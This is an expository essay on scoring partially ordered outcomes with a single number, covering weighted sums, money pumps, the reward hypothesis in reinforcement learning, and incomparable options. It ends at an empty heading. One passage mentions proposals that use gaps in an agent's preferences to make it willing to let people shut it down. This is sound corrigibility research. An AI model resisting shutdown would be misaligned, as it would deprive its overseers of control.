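# Scoring Partially Ordered Outcomes with One Number: Preference Cycles, Odd Rankings and the Alternatives

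## Partial orders, scores and sums

A partial order is a transitive ranking that leaves some pairs of things unranked. Such rankings arise when outcomes differ in more than one respect, as when one flat is cheaper than another but further from work, or one treatment acts faster but has worse side effects. People often choose between such outcomes by giving each a single number, usually its total points on the separate criteria, and taking the one with the highest total. Cost-benefit analysis does this in units of money. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards, does it in units of reward. But numbers rank every pair of outcomes, so the totals always add rankings that the partial order did not contain. Decision theory, the study of what makes preferences coherent and how they bear on choice, has the tools for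 working out what those added rankings are.

### Preference and dominance

The basic notion is weak preference: an agent weakly prefers X to Y if she takes X to be at least as good as Y. The other notions follow from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. She strictly prefers X to Y if she weakly prefers X to Y and not the other way round, and she is indifferent between them if weak preference runs in both directions. Two conditions turn a heap of such comparisons into a ranking from top to bottom. Transitivity means that whoever weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. Completeness means that for any X and Y weak preference runs in at least one direction, so that the agent either ranks the two or holds them equally good. A partial order keeps transitivity and gives up completeness. (Mathematicians also count complete rankings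 as partial orders, as a limiting case, but the cases of interest are those with a gap.)

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, imagine an autonomous taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Leave out energy, and suppose that the taxi has three routes, with points for safety first and for timeliness second:

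A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3), C = (1, 1).

Route A is as quick as route C and safer, so A dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Route B also dominates C, because it is as safe as C and quicker. Neither A nor B dominates the other. If the points are the only information we have, A and B are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Dominance is transitive, so it gives a partial order in which C is below both A and B, and A and B are unranked relative to each other.

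The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a ranking: those an agent can close in exactly one way, usually because she has not yet looked or thought hard enough; those she could close in several ways; and those she cannot close at all, because the advantages of the options cannot be put on a common scale. Its example of the third kind is a choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. The taxi's gap could be of any kind. If the company has a settled rate of exchange between minutes and accidents but has not written it down, then a single number is the right answer and only has to be found. In the other two cases no such number exists already, so anyone who writes one down is deciding what the rate should be.

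### What a weighted sum adds

A weighted sum multiplies each criterion's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. With positive weights v for safety and w for timeliness, route A gets 3v + w, route B gets v + 3w and route C gets v + w. A is ahead of C by 2v and B is ahead of C by 2w, so both rank above C for any positive weights. More generally, if X dominates Y, then X scores at least as high as Y on every criterion and higher on at least one, so a weighted sum with positive weights always ranks X above Y.

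The order of the incomparable pair, A and B, depends on the weights. A's score minus B's is 2v − 2w, which is positive when safety has the larger weight and negative when timeliness does.

| Weights (safety, timeliness) | A = (3, 1) | B = (1, 3) | C = (1, 1) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | A, then B, then C |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | B, then A, then C |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | A and B level, then C |

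The points are the same in every row, so the weights alone determine how A and B compare. Equal weights still rank the two routes, because they make A and B equally good. The meaning of the weights also depends on the units. Suppose an engineer starts recording timeliness in tenths of a point but leaves the weights at 2 and 1. The routes become (3, 10), (1, 30) and (1, 10), and their totals become 16, 32 and 12. B now scores higher than A, although the roads have not changed.

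The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that scores can represent an incomplete ranking in the sense that a better outcome always gets a higher score, although a higher score does not then imply a better outcome. The entry also cites the economist Robert Aumann's result that, under fairly wide conditions, the set of all such scoring functions is enough to recover the original ranking. In the taxi example, A beats C under every pair of positive weights but beats B under only some of them, so one could tell which routes dominate which from the full set of weightings, but not from any single one.

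### Why a fixed score cannot produce a cycle

A preference cycle is a case in which an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Suppose that she prefers one outcome to another exactly when its score u is higher, where u gives every outcome one real number. Then:

1. The cycle would require u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X).
2. Real numbers are totally ordered, so it would follow that u(X) > u(X), which is false of every number.

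The proof doesn't use weights or addition, so it covers any fixed score, however badly chosen. There is also a converse for finite sets of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the theorem that a score representing an agent's preferences exists if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Using a score therefore rules out cycles but also makes the preferences complete, whether or not the user wants that.

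Preference cycles are worth avoiding. The usual argument for this is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that stamps and money can be traded against each other and that each preferred swap remains worth some payment regardless of earlier swaps. Philosophers have disputed these assumptions, but an automated agent that trades on its preferences comes close to meeting both.

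The proof depends on the scores being fixed. In practice, cycles still arise when people treat incomparable options as equal, when the scores depend on which options are being compared, or when a procedure counts wins on separate criteria. In an example of the second case, in the spirit of the philosopher Larry Temkin, a buyer focuses on speed when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C, so her three preferences need not be transitive. John Broome replies that if being compared with a different car changes something about the option, its description should include that change, and if it changes nothing, the car's desirability should stay the same. This defends transitivity for fully described options, but it is less help to a buyer who keeps switching criteria.

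### Reward, return and policy

In reinforcement learning an agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the agent observes something, acts, and receives a scalar reward, that is, a single number. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over time, and "over time" usually means a discounted sum, known as the return:

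return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return; with γ = 0.5, it adds only 2.5. An agent that could instead have a reward of 6 at the first step should wait for the 10 if γ = 0.9 and take the 6 if γ = 0.5. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the quantity to maximise is the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each policy has one expected return from a given starting point. This is a fixed score, so ranking policies by it cannot produce a cycle.

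If the agent has several criteria, the designer has to combine them before the agent receives the reward. As *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states, an agent with a scalar reward is maximising either only one of its competing objectives or some combination of them. The usual combination is a weighted sum at each step, which makes the return a sum with the same weights. If the taxi earns two points for each unit of safety and one for each unit of timeliness, the return for a whole journey is twice its discounted total of safety plus its discounted total of timeliness, so the first row of the table applies to journeys as it did to routes.

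Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until we know how rewards add up and which preferences the totals represent. They compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and preferences to what the language is about. On this account, two quite different scoring functions can mean the same thing, provided they order everything the same way. Asking what a scalar reward can express therefore means asking which preferences it can represent.

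### The four axioms

To average scores sensibly, one needs to know how far apart the outcomes are, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives an example. Two gambles each have two equally likely outcomes, scored 2 and 4 in the first and 0 and 5 in the second. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the scores record only the order of the outcomes, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, 5 against 3.

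Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got at the distances by asking about lotteries. Suppose that a traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what her preferences among lotteries must be like for such a scale to exist. Their theorem has four axioms:

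1. *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
3. *Independence.* If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble with X among its prizes to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
4. *Continuity.* If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, there is some probability of X, with Z otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as Y for certain.

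Her preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a score for outcomes, whose expected value ranks all lotteries as she does. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. Aumann later studied preferences without the completeness axiom, and Melvin Hausner dropped continuity and derived utilities with several dimensions.

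Goals with several criteria can violate independence as well as completeness, and a goal that includes a limit often violates independence. Suppose an animal wants as much food as it can get, as long as its expected safety balance does not fall below zero. The meadow gives 1 unit of food and a balance of 0, the riverbank gives 3 units and a balance of −1, and the burrow gives no food and a balance of +1. The animal prefers the meadow because the riverbank breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the animal goes to its chosen feeding ground or to the burrow. Choosing the meadow then yields 0.5 units of food on average and a balance of 0.5, while choosing the riverbank yields 1.5 units and a balance of 0. Both choices are within the limit, so the animal now prefers the riverbank, a reversal that independence forbids.

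Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, correctly conclude from cases of this kind that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal. Bowling and colleagues accept this but are inclined to find fault with the goal. Before the toss, the animal's best plan is to go to the riverbank if the coin does not send it to the burrow. Once the coin has ruled out the burrow, the riverbank alone is over the limit, and the meadow is best. The animal's best choice thus depends on a burrow it could have gone to but did not, which is harder to defend than a bare violation of independence. The problem comes from a drive that works as a limit rather than from the number of drives, since a fixed function can collapse many drives into one number, as Hamidi and Deacon themselves grant.

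### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that we can understand having any goal or purpose as trying to maximise the expected sum of a scalar reward. This reward hypothesis is stated too loosely to prove or refute, and Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which assumptions it depends on.

They begin with assumptions that give the wording a definite sense. A goal is a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length of history onwards, the histories it leads to are always at least as good. The "cumulative sum" may use a discount that varies from one step to the next, and it too has to be ahead, or level, from some point onwards. The hypothesis then holds for a goal if there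 are a reward and a discount that rank policies as the goal does. (A curious consequence is that two policies that overtake each other for ever remain unranked, even by reward. Completeness over histories does not guarantee it over policies.)

The four axioms yield a utility function over histories, and the reward for a step can then be defined as the change in utility that the step brings. But this change may depend on everything that happened before, so computing the reward could require a perfect memory. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Their main theorem is that, under their assumptions, a Markov reward that captures a goal exists if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms.

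The fifth axiom concerns what happens to a preference when the same step comes first in both cases. Let t be a step and let h and k be two histories that might follow it. In terms of utilities, the axiom comes to this:

u(t, then h) − u(t, then k) = γ(t) × [u(h) − u(k)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on nothing but t. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, or leave it alone, or wipe it out; it can never reverse it. Now let k be the empty history, with utility zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t by itself. The equation becomes u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is just the discounted sum, built up one step at a time. When γ(t) is always 1, the axiom has a homely reading: an agent who faces two histories with equal probability does not care which of them a given step delays, even if it likes one far more than the other.

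Some clear goals fail this test. For example, an agent that passes through two rooms may need to turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. The better second turn is then whichever one the agent has not yet made. Changing the first turn reverses the ranking of the options for the second, which no discount of zero or more can do. This goal has no incomparable outcomes, and the problem goes away if the agent's observations include a record of the first turn, because the reward can then depend on it. The fifth axiom is therefore about memory, and we have to look for conflict between criteria in the first four.

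Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness, the first of the four axioms, permits indifference but not the absence of a preference. Anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can therefore encode in a reward only goals that reject incomparability and incommensurability (the lack of a common measure). Their examples come from the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values. Happiness and justice may not be comparable in the abstract, and a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They do not want to abandon reward, but they advise knowing what one gives up by writing down a reward function and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

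Hamidi and Deacon go further, arguing that completeness fails for living things because organisms in different ecological niches have no common ranking. This is less persuasive than their point about limits. We can infer little about whether a single grasshopper's preferences have gaps from the fact that grass and grasshoppers cannot be ranked against each other.

A defender of scalar reward does better to accept that incomparability exists than to deny it. The taxi has to take some route, so if a preference is just a disposition to choose, as some economists hold, preferences are automatically complete. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. The entry also reports a requirement weaker than completeness, due to Richard Jeffrey, that most decision theorists accept: preferences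 may have gaps, as long as one could fill them without breaking transitivity or any other rule of rationality. Weighted sums meet the demand for transitivity, because every pair of positive weights extends the dominance order of the three routes to a complete and transitive ranking. However, there are too many such rankings to settle which route the taxi should take. Weights of 2 and 1 send it down a different road from weights of 1 and 2, and both choices are equally coherent.

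## Incomparable careers scored as if they were equal

With equal weights, the taxi's two good routes counted as equally good. Philosophers have a simple test for whether two options are equal when neither seems better.

### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Suppose that the accountancy job, A, pays £50,000 a year and the skydiving job, B, pays £30,000, and that someone who knows both jobs well thinks neither better than the other. The accountancy firm now raises its offer to £52,000. This improved job, A+, is better than A, because it is the same job with more money. Yet the extra £2,000 need not settle the matter, and A+ may still be no better than B. The argument then runs:

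1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts line 3. So A and B are not equally good.

Lines 1 and 5 together imply that A and B are incomparable. A+ and B are also incomparable, because if B were better than A+, or equally good, it would be better than A, which line 1 rules out.

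Ronald de Sousa published an early version of the argument in 1974, and Joseph Raz made it well known in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Boot notes that Raz called the phenomenon a failure of transitivity. "Neither better nor worse" holds between A+ and B and between B and A, but not between A+ and A. Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) why the argument needs the raise. If each tie in someone's complete preferences were replaced with a gap, she could go on choosing exactly as before. A gap therefore differs from a tie in practice only when one of the options gets slightly better or worse.

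Line 4 relies on transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument can count against completeness only for someone who already has a reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. One could instead say that A equals B and B equals A+, but that equality is not transitive. Gustafsson gives a case where this sounds natural. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. The careers differ from this case because nobody overlooks £2,000. Still, the objection is logically correct, so the argument needs some support from what happens to people who treat such pairs as ties.

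### What a score does to the three careers

If u is the score, scoring A and B as equal means u(A) = u(B), and scoring B and A+ as equal means u(B) = u(A+), so u(A) = u(A+). But A+ is better than A, so u(A+) must be greater than u(A), and no numbers can satisfy all three conditions.

A program can still treat the pairs as ties if it compares them one at a time and never writes down all the scores. Suppose it holds A+ and swaps whenever it finds neither option better. It swaps A+ for B when offered B, then B for A when offered A. It has now lost £2,000 a year without making any swap it counted as a loss. Because it prefers A+ to A, it will pay a fee to get the raise back, and the cycle can repeat.

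This loop has only one strict preference, for A+ over A, and the other two links are assumed ties. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* (2023) uses a condition, due to the economist Kotaro Suzumura, that forbids such loops. Under this condition, a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, must never lead back to its start through a strict preference. The partial order of the careers meets the condition because it does not rank B against A or A+. The loop appears only when someone treats those missing comparisons as ties.

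A fixed score prevents the loop by ranking B. Give accountancy 2 points for excitement and skydiving 6, and let the score be the salary plus some sum of money for each point. The totals, in thousands of pounds, are:

| Value of one point of excitement | A | A+ | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | 58 | 60 | 54 | A+, then A, then B |
| £5,000 | 60 | 62 | 60 | A+, then A and B level |
| £5,250 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | A+, then B, then A |
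| £5,500 | 61 | 63 | 63 | A+ and B level, then A |
| £6,000 | 62 | 64 | 66 | B, then A+, then A |

Every row ranks B above A or below A+, and any formula that scores A+ above A must do the same. If B's number is no higher than A's, it is lower than A+'s. The person choosing had no view on how many pounds a point of excitement is worth, so the ranking is an artefact of the rate.

Engineers routinely set such rates. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how a self-driving car's planning software gives each possible path a single score, a weighted total for safety, comfort, progress, lane-keeping and energy use. The engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. According to Wang, nobody claims that the final weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk among people.

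### Gap, parity, vagueness or ignorance

Philosophers disagree about why a small raise fails to tip the choice, and their explanations have different consequences for scoring. Raz thinks the ranking has a real gap, so there is nothing further to find out. If he is right, a single score always adds something false. An honest scorer has to keep salary and excitement separate, or use a range of exchange rates between them and report a ranking only where every rate gives the same one. With rates from £4,000 to £6,000, accountancy beats skydiving at every rate if it pays more than £54,000, loses at every rate if it pays less than £46,000, and is unranked against skydiving in between.

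Chang thinks this explanation assumes what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that two things are comparable only if one is better than the other or they are equally good. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. One of her arguments for it starts with a skydiving job so dangerous and badly paid that accountancy is plainly better, then improves the job in small steps, each in only one respect. The two careers are comparable at the start. If no such step can make a comparable pair incomparable, they are still comparable when the job has become as good as B, although by then none of the usual three relations holds. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, suspects a sorites here, the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet the heap eventually disappears. That seems a serious difficulty, since the argument needs the careers to stay comparable however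 many small steps it takes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves "incomparable" for pairs between which no positive relation holds, so careers on a par would not qualify. They are incomparable in the wider sense used for the taxi's routes. Parity is no easier to score than incomparability in the narrow sense, because numerical scores rank every pair as better, worse or equal. But the two differ in what an agent should do next. According to Wang, Chang holds that picking arbitrarily between options on a par is never intrinsically permissible, and that a machine facing a hard choice should halt and wait for a human.

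John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. "Better than", like "bald", has borderline cases, and the comparison of A with B is one. On a common account of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true however we sharpen the vague word, and each rate between money and excitement is one way to sharpen "better than". A+ is better than A at every rate, so that claim is true. A is better than B only at some rates, so that claim is neither true nor false. But at every rate either one career is better or they tie, so completeness is true and line 1 of the argument is unsettled. On this view a scorer who picks one rate from the range says nothing false. She settles a borderline case by decision, and she should then keep to her rate. If she uses £6,000 when comparing A+ with B and £4,000 when comparing B with A, she swaps A+ for B and then B for A, and ends up with a worse career than she started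 with, as the program did.

Scoring is easiest to defend if the careers seem incomparable only because we don't know the correct rate, since we then only have to estimate the score, as with the taxi company's unwritten rate. Suppose that every rate from £4,000 to £6,000 is equally likely to be correct. At the average, £5,000, A and B score 60 each and A+ scores 62. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore choose A+, which is A with a small raise, even though there is a one in four chance that B is better. So ignorance of the rate doesn't explain why a careful person might remain undecided after the raise, unless she also can't say how likely the various rates are.

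Wang rejects the ignorance explanation for another reason. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would have remained hard even if the student could have foreseen exactly how much good he would do in either place. This shows that the student did not merely lack facts about the consequences. But a defender of the ignorance explanation can reply that the student did not know how much the consequences mattered, and could not have learned this from perfect foresight.

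### The money pump for gaps

A person with gaps in her preferences has not said that A and B are equal, so the loop of swaps does not automatically catch her. In 1997 Chang suggested a case in which she may lose the raise anyway, and Gustafsson examines it at length. The agent holds A+ and knows beforehand everything that will happen:

1. It can keep A+, or give it up and go on to a choice between A and B.
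2. If it goes on, it chooses A or B.

The agent does not prefer A+ to B, so giving up A+ and going on seems allowed. It also does not prefer B to A, so taking A seems allowed. An agent that does both ends up with A when it could have just kept A+.

Nothing forces the agent to do this, as Gustafsson grants, and a would-be exploiter may find that he has merely exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson's own view is that a prudent agent keeps A+, since going on can lead to nothing it prefers and may lead to something worse. He then builds a longer series of offers that turns this prudence against the agent. Put in terms of the careers, the agent starts in accountancy at £52,000, prefers more pay to less in the same job, and cannot rank any of the accountancy salaries below against the skydiving ones:

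1. It can accept accountancy at £51,000 and stop, or go on.
2. It can accept accountancy at £50,000 and stop, or go on.
3. It can accept skydiving at £30,000 and stop, or go on.
4. It can take skydiving at £29,000, or keep accountancy at £52,000.

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might choose either job. Refusing the third offer therefore risks skydiving at £29,000 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to skydiving at £30,000, so a prudent agent would accept. The second offer then amounts to a choice between accountancy at £50,000 and skydiving at £30,000, and again the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks accountancy at £50,000 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to accountancy at £51,000. The agent accepts the first offer and earns £1,000 a year less than it would have by refusing every offer.

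This argument matters because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Elliott Thornley contests the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. He disputes the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show any agent who does not maximise expected utility risks choosing a plan that is worse than another available to it. He points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about such plans. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions, including that the agent ignores what it has already refused.

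Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ then takes B rather than A. In the longer series, an agent that has refused skydiving at £30,000 will not take it at £29,000, so it keeps accountancy at £52,000. Knowing this, it need not accept the third offer out of caution. It also need not worry about the second, because after refusing £51,000 it will not take £50,000. It ends up with either its original job or skydiving at £30,000, and neither is a loss.

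The rule also never makes the agent act against a preference. Suppose that it forbids A, because the agent has refused A+, and leaves only another option, C. If C were worse than A, then by transitivity it would also be worse than A+, so both A and C would be worse than the option the agent refused. An agent that knew the offers and thought ahead would not have refused A+. An agent that did not know the offers may well lose money, but Thornley can blame the loss on its lack of knowledge rather than its preferences.

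Petersen generalises the idea. His agent considers the plans still open to it that are acceptable by its preferences, and discards any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that if preferences are stable and contain no loops of Suzumura's kind, an agent that looks ahead in this way neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain. With some further assumptions, the result extends to choices under uncertainty. A cruder policy of swapping only for something strictly better can pass up a sure gain. For example, an accountant in A who could reach A+ only through B would never get there. Petersen's rule lets her end with A+ or with B, but not with A.

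Gustafsson had already criticised rules of this sort for making rational choice depend on history. Suppose two people with the same preferences must choose between jobs A and B, and one has turned down A+ while the other was never offered it. Thornley's rule allows only the second person to take A, although both have the same jobs open to them. Gustafsson regards A+ as a sunk cost and thinks rational choice should depend only on the options still available.

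This has some force as a claim about rationality, but much less against someone designing an artificial agent. She can simply give the agent a memory of its refusals, and it loses nothing it cares about by following the rule. Gustafsson's position also has an awkward consequence. An agent that is certain it would take B must still keep A+, because of a choice of A that it knows it will not make. The rule does have a technical limitation, because a Markov reward cannot enforce it unless the observations include a record of refused offers, just as the agent in the two rooms needed a record of its first turn.

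In the discussion of Petersen's article, John Wentworth raised a different worry. He argued that the agent chooses a plan at the outset and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps disappear in practice. This matters for proposals that deliberately use gaps to make an agent willing to let people shut it down. Petersen replies that what the agent might do on other occasions also matters. Offered A, A+ and B, it may take B today and A+ tomorrow, but never A. Indifference between A+ and B would explain those choices too, but an indifferent agent offered A+, B and a slightly improved B has to take the improved B, while an agent with a gap may still take A+. The reply shows that the gap makes a difference across occasions, but it does not answer Wentworth's point about a single run, which may be all that matters for an agent that chooses its plan only once.

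### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang's main claim is that AI agents built to optimise cannot recognise incomparable options, which he calls incommensurable. He considers two ways of optimising for several objectives. One is to combine them in a single total, which presupposes completeness. The other is to compute the Pareto front, the set of available options that no other available option dominates. With the three careers, the front contains A+ and B but not A. However, two options can both be on the front without being incomparable. Both jobs would be on it even if the accountancy firm paid a million pounds, since skydiving would still be more exciting. So would two baskets of fruit between which a shopper was exactly indifferent, if one had more apples and the other more oranges.

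According to Wang, this causes trouble even when everyone agrees about values. Experts might all accept that fairness and efficiency matter and that no exact rate between them is correct, and an agent with one set of weights would then disagree with all of them. Data about people's choices do not solve the problem. If someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may prefer it, she may have picked it arbitrarily, or she may have come to prefer it by thinking it over. The same uncertainty arises when human raters have to choose the better of two answers from a language model. Wang adds that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. This point is weaker because, as he admits, people have long let ordinary software decide things for them without requiring it to be able to find a choice hard.

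Wang's impossibility claim is right about agents that have only a fixed total or a bare test for dominance, but his own remedy shows that it is too strong for optimisers in general. Following Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either, he imagines an agent containing several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent prefers one option to another only when every model ranks it higher. With two models, one might value a point of excitement at £4,000 and the other at £6,000. They rank A and B differently, and also A+ and B, but both rank A+ above A. Both also rank accountancy at £55,000 above skydiving. The pair therefore passes the small-improvement test, and it consists of two ordinary optimisers and a check on whether their rankings match.

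The remedy has limits that Wang does not discuss. Two careers tie in both models only if they have the same salary and the same excitement, so the agent can never find two different careers exactly equal, and it would treat the shopper's fruit baskets as a hard choice. Its verdicts also depend on the range of weights. With rates of £4,900 and £5,100, both models rank A+ above B, so the choice is no longer hard. Whoever sets the range therefore decides which choices are hard, and the models' disagreement doesn't show whether its source is a real gap, a vague word or ignorance of the right rate. Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which uses ranges of weights and assumes that a correct set exists, but the difference is in how people interpret the weights.

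He also does not accept entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the options, as a sign of hardness, because a 50/50 split can come from incomparability, equality or mere uncertainty. That is true of a single pair, but choices from several sets of options reveal more, as Petersen's improved B shows. Even these choices cannot always identify the cause, because an agent whose weights drifted from day to day would behave much like one with a gap. A language model can also describe a choice as hard and explain why, but on Wang's view it is then playing the part of someone making the decision, not weighing objectives of its own.

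Once an agent has recognised a hard choice, it can pass it to a person, pick at random, or revise its objectives until it has a preference. Wang doubts that present systems can revise their objectives as people do, and he is unsure whether anyone should want them to. A car in traffic cannot hand every hard choice to its driver. Slower decisions leave more time to involve people, as in Wang's example of allocating donated livers in the United States, which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues studied. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and distances organs travelled under each. They plotted the policies that no other policy dominated and left the choice among them to the policy community. A policy can still use a single number. One ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, but people can see how each size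 of penalty affects deaths and fairness before they choose one.

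## Three candidates compared on three criteria

Someone who cannot justify an exchange rate between criteria may try to do without one, by comparing the options two at a time and choosing whichever is better on more criteria. Suppose that a firm has three applicants for a job:

| Applicant | Test mark (out of 100) | Years of experience | Interview rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | 7 |
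| B | 80 | 12 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The applicants rank A-B-C on the test, B-C-A on experience, and C-A-B in the interview. No applicant dominates another. A beats B on the test and the interview, B beats C on the test and experience, and C beats A on experience and the interview. Each of these wins is on two of the three criteria, so the firm prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785, with voters in place of criteria. There are 216 ways to rank three applicants on three criteria, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If the rankings were independent and random, a cycle would occur one time in 18.

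A firm that compares applicants in pairs may never notice that its preferences form a cycle. If it starts with A and B, A wins, then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins, then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins, then loses to B. In each case, the applicant considered last gets the job. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky wrote that such dependence on the order of comparison is undesirable in any decision rule.

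### Rescaling within the pair

Counting criteria looks quite different from adding up scores, but one way of adding up scores comes to the same thing. Marks, years and ratings have different units, so analysts often rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 before they add:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If the lowest and highest scores come from the two applicants being compared, the better applicant on each criterion gets 1 and the worse gets 0, whatever the size of the gap. B's ten-year lead over A is worth one point, and a ten-day lead would be worth the same. With equal weights, an applicant's total is the number of criteria on which she wins, so the totals produce the same cycle, with a score of 2 to 1 in each comparison.

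The proof that rules out cycles needs fixed scores, and here A's total is 2 beside B but 1 beside C.

Unequal weights leave all three comparisons unchanged if each weight is less than half the total, because any two criteria then outweigh the third. Weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, for example, have the same effect as equal ones. If one weight is more than half the total, the cycle disappears, but that criterion alone decides every comparison in which the applicants differ on it.

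### Rank reversal

The obvious repair is to rescale each criterion once, over all applicants. Test marks then run from 50 to 90, so B's 80 becomes 0.75. Experience runs from 2 to 12 years and interview ratings from 5 to 10. The equal-weight totals are 1.4 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.8 for C. Each applicant has one total, so there is no cycle, and C gets the job.

The totals still depend on who has applied. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, applies with a test mark of 50, two years of experience and an interview rating of 0. All the others dominate D.

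| Applicants | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.4 | 1.75 | 1.8 | | C, B, A |
| A, B, C and D | 1.7 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 0 | B, C, A, D |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | | | A, B |
| B and C | | 2 | 1 | | B, C |
| A and C | 1 | | 2 | | C, A |

D has no chance of getting the job, but if D applies, the job goes to B instead of C. This is called rank reversal. D's interview rating stretches the interview scale from 5–10 to 0–10, which halves the value of each rating point and therefore halves C's lead over B on that criterion. A withdrawal can also cause rank reversal. If C drops out, B falls from above A to below A.

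When the pairwise comparisons form a cycle, some reversal of this kind is unavoidable. When only two applicants remain, rescaling over everyone is the same as rescaling within the pair, so the three possible pairs still form a cycle. The ranking of all three applicants is transitive, so it must disagree with at least one of those pairs. The firm has replaced a visible inconsistency with one that appears only when somebody applies or withdraws.

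To avoid reversals, the firm has to fix the ends of each scale in advance. If tests run from 0 to 100, experience from 0 to 20 years and interviews from 0 to 10, the totals are 1.7 for A, 1.9 for B and 2.0 for C, whoever else applies. But these end points implicitly set exchange rates between the criteria, since they make 20 years of experience worth 100 marks. If the firm starts the test scale at a pass mark of 40 instead, the totals become about 1.63, 1.77 and 1.67, and B gets the job instead of C.

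### May's marriage partners

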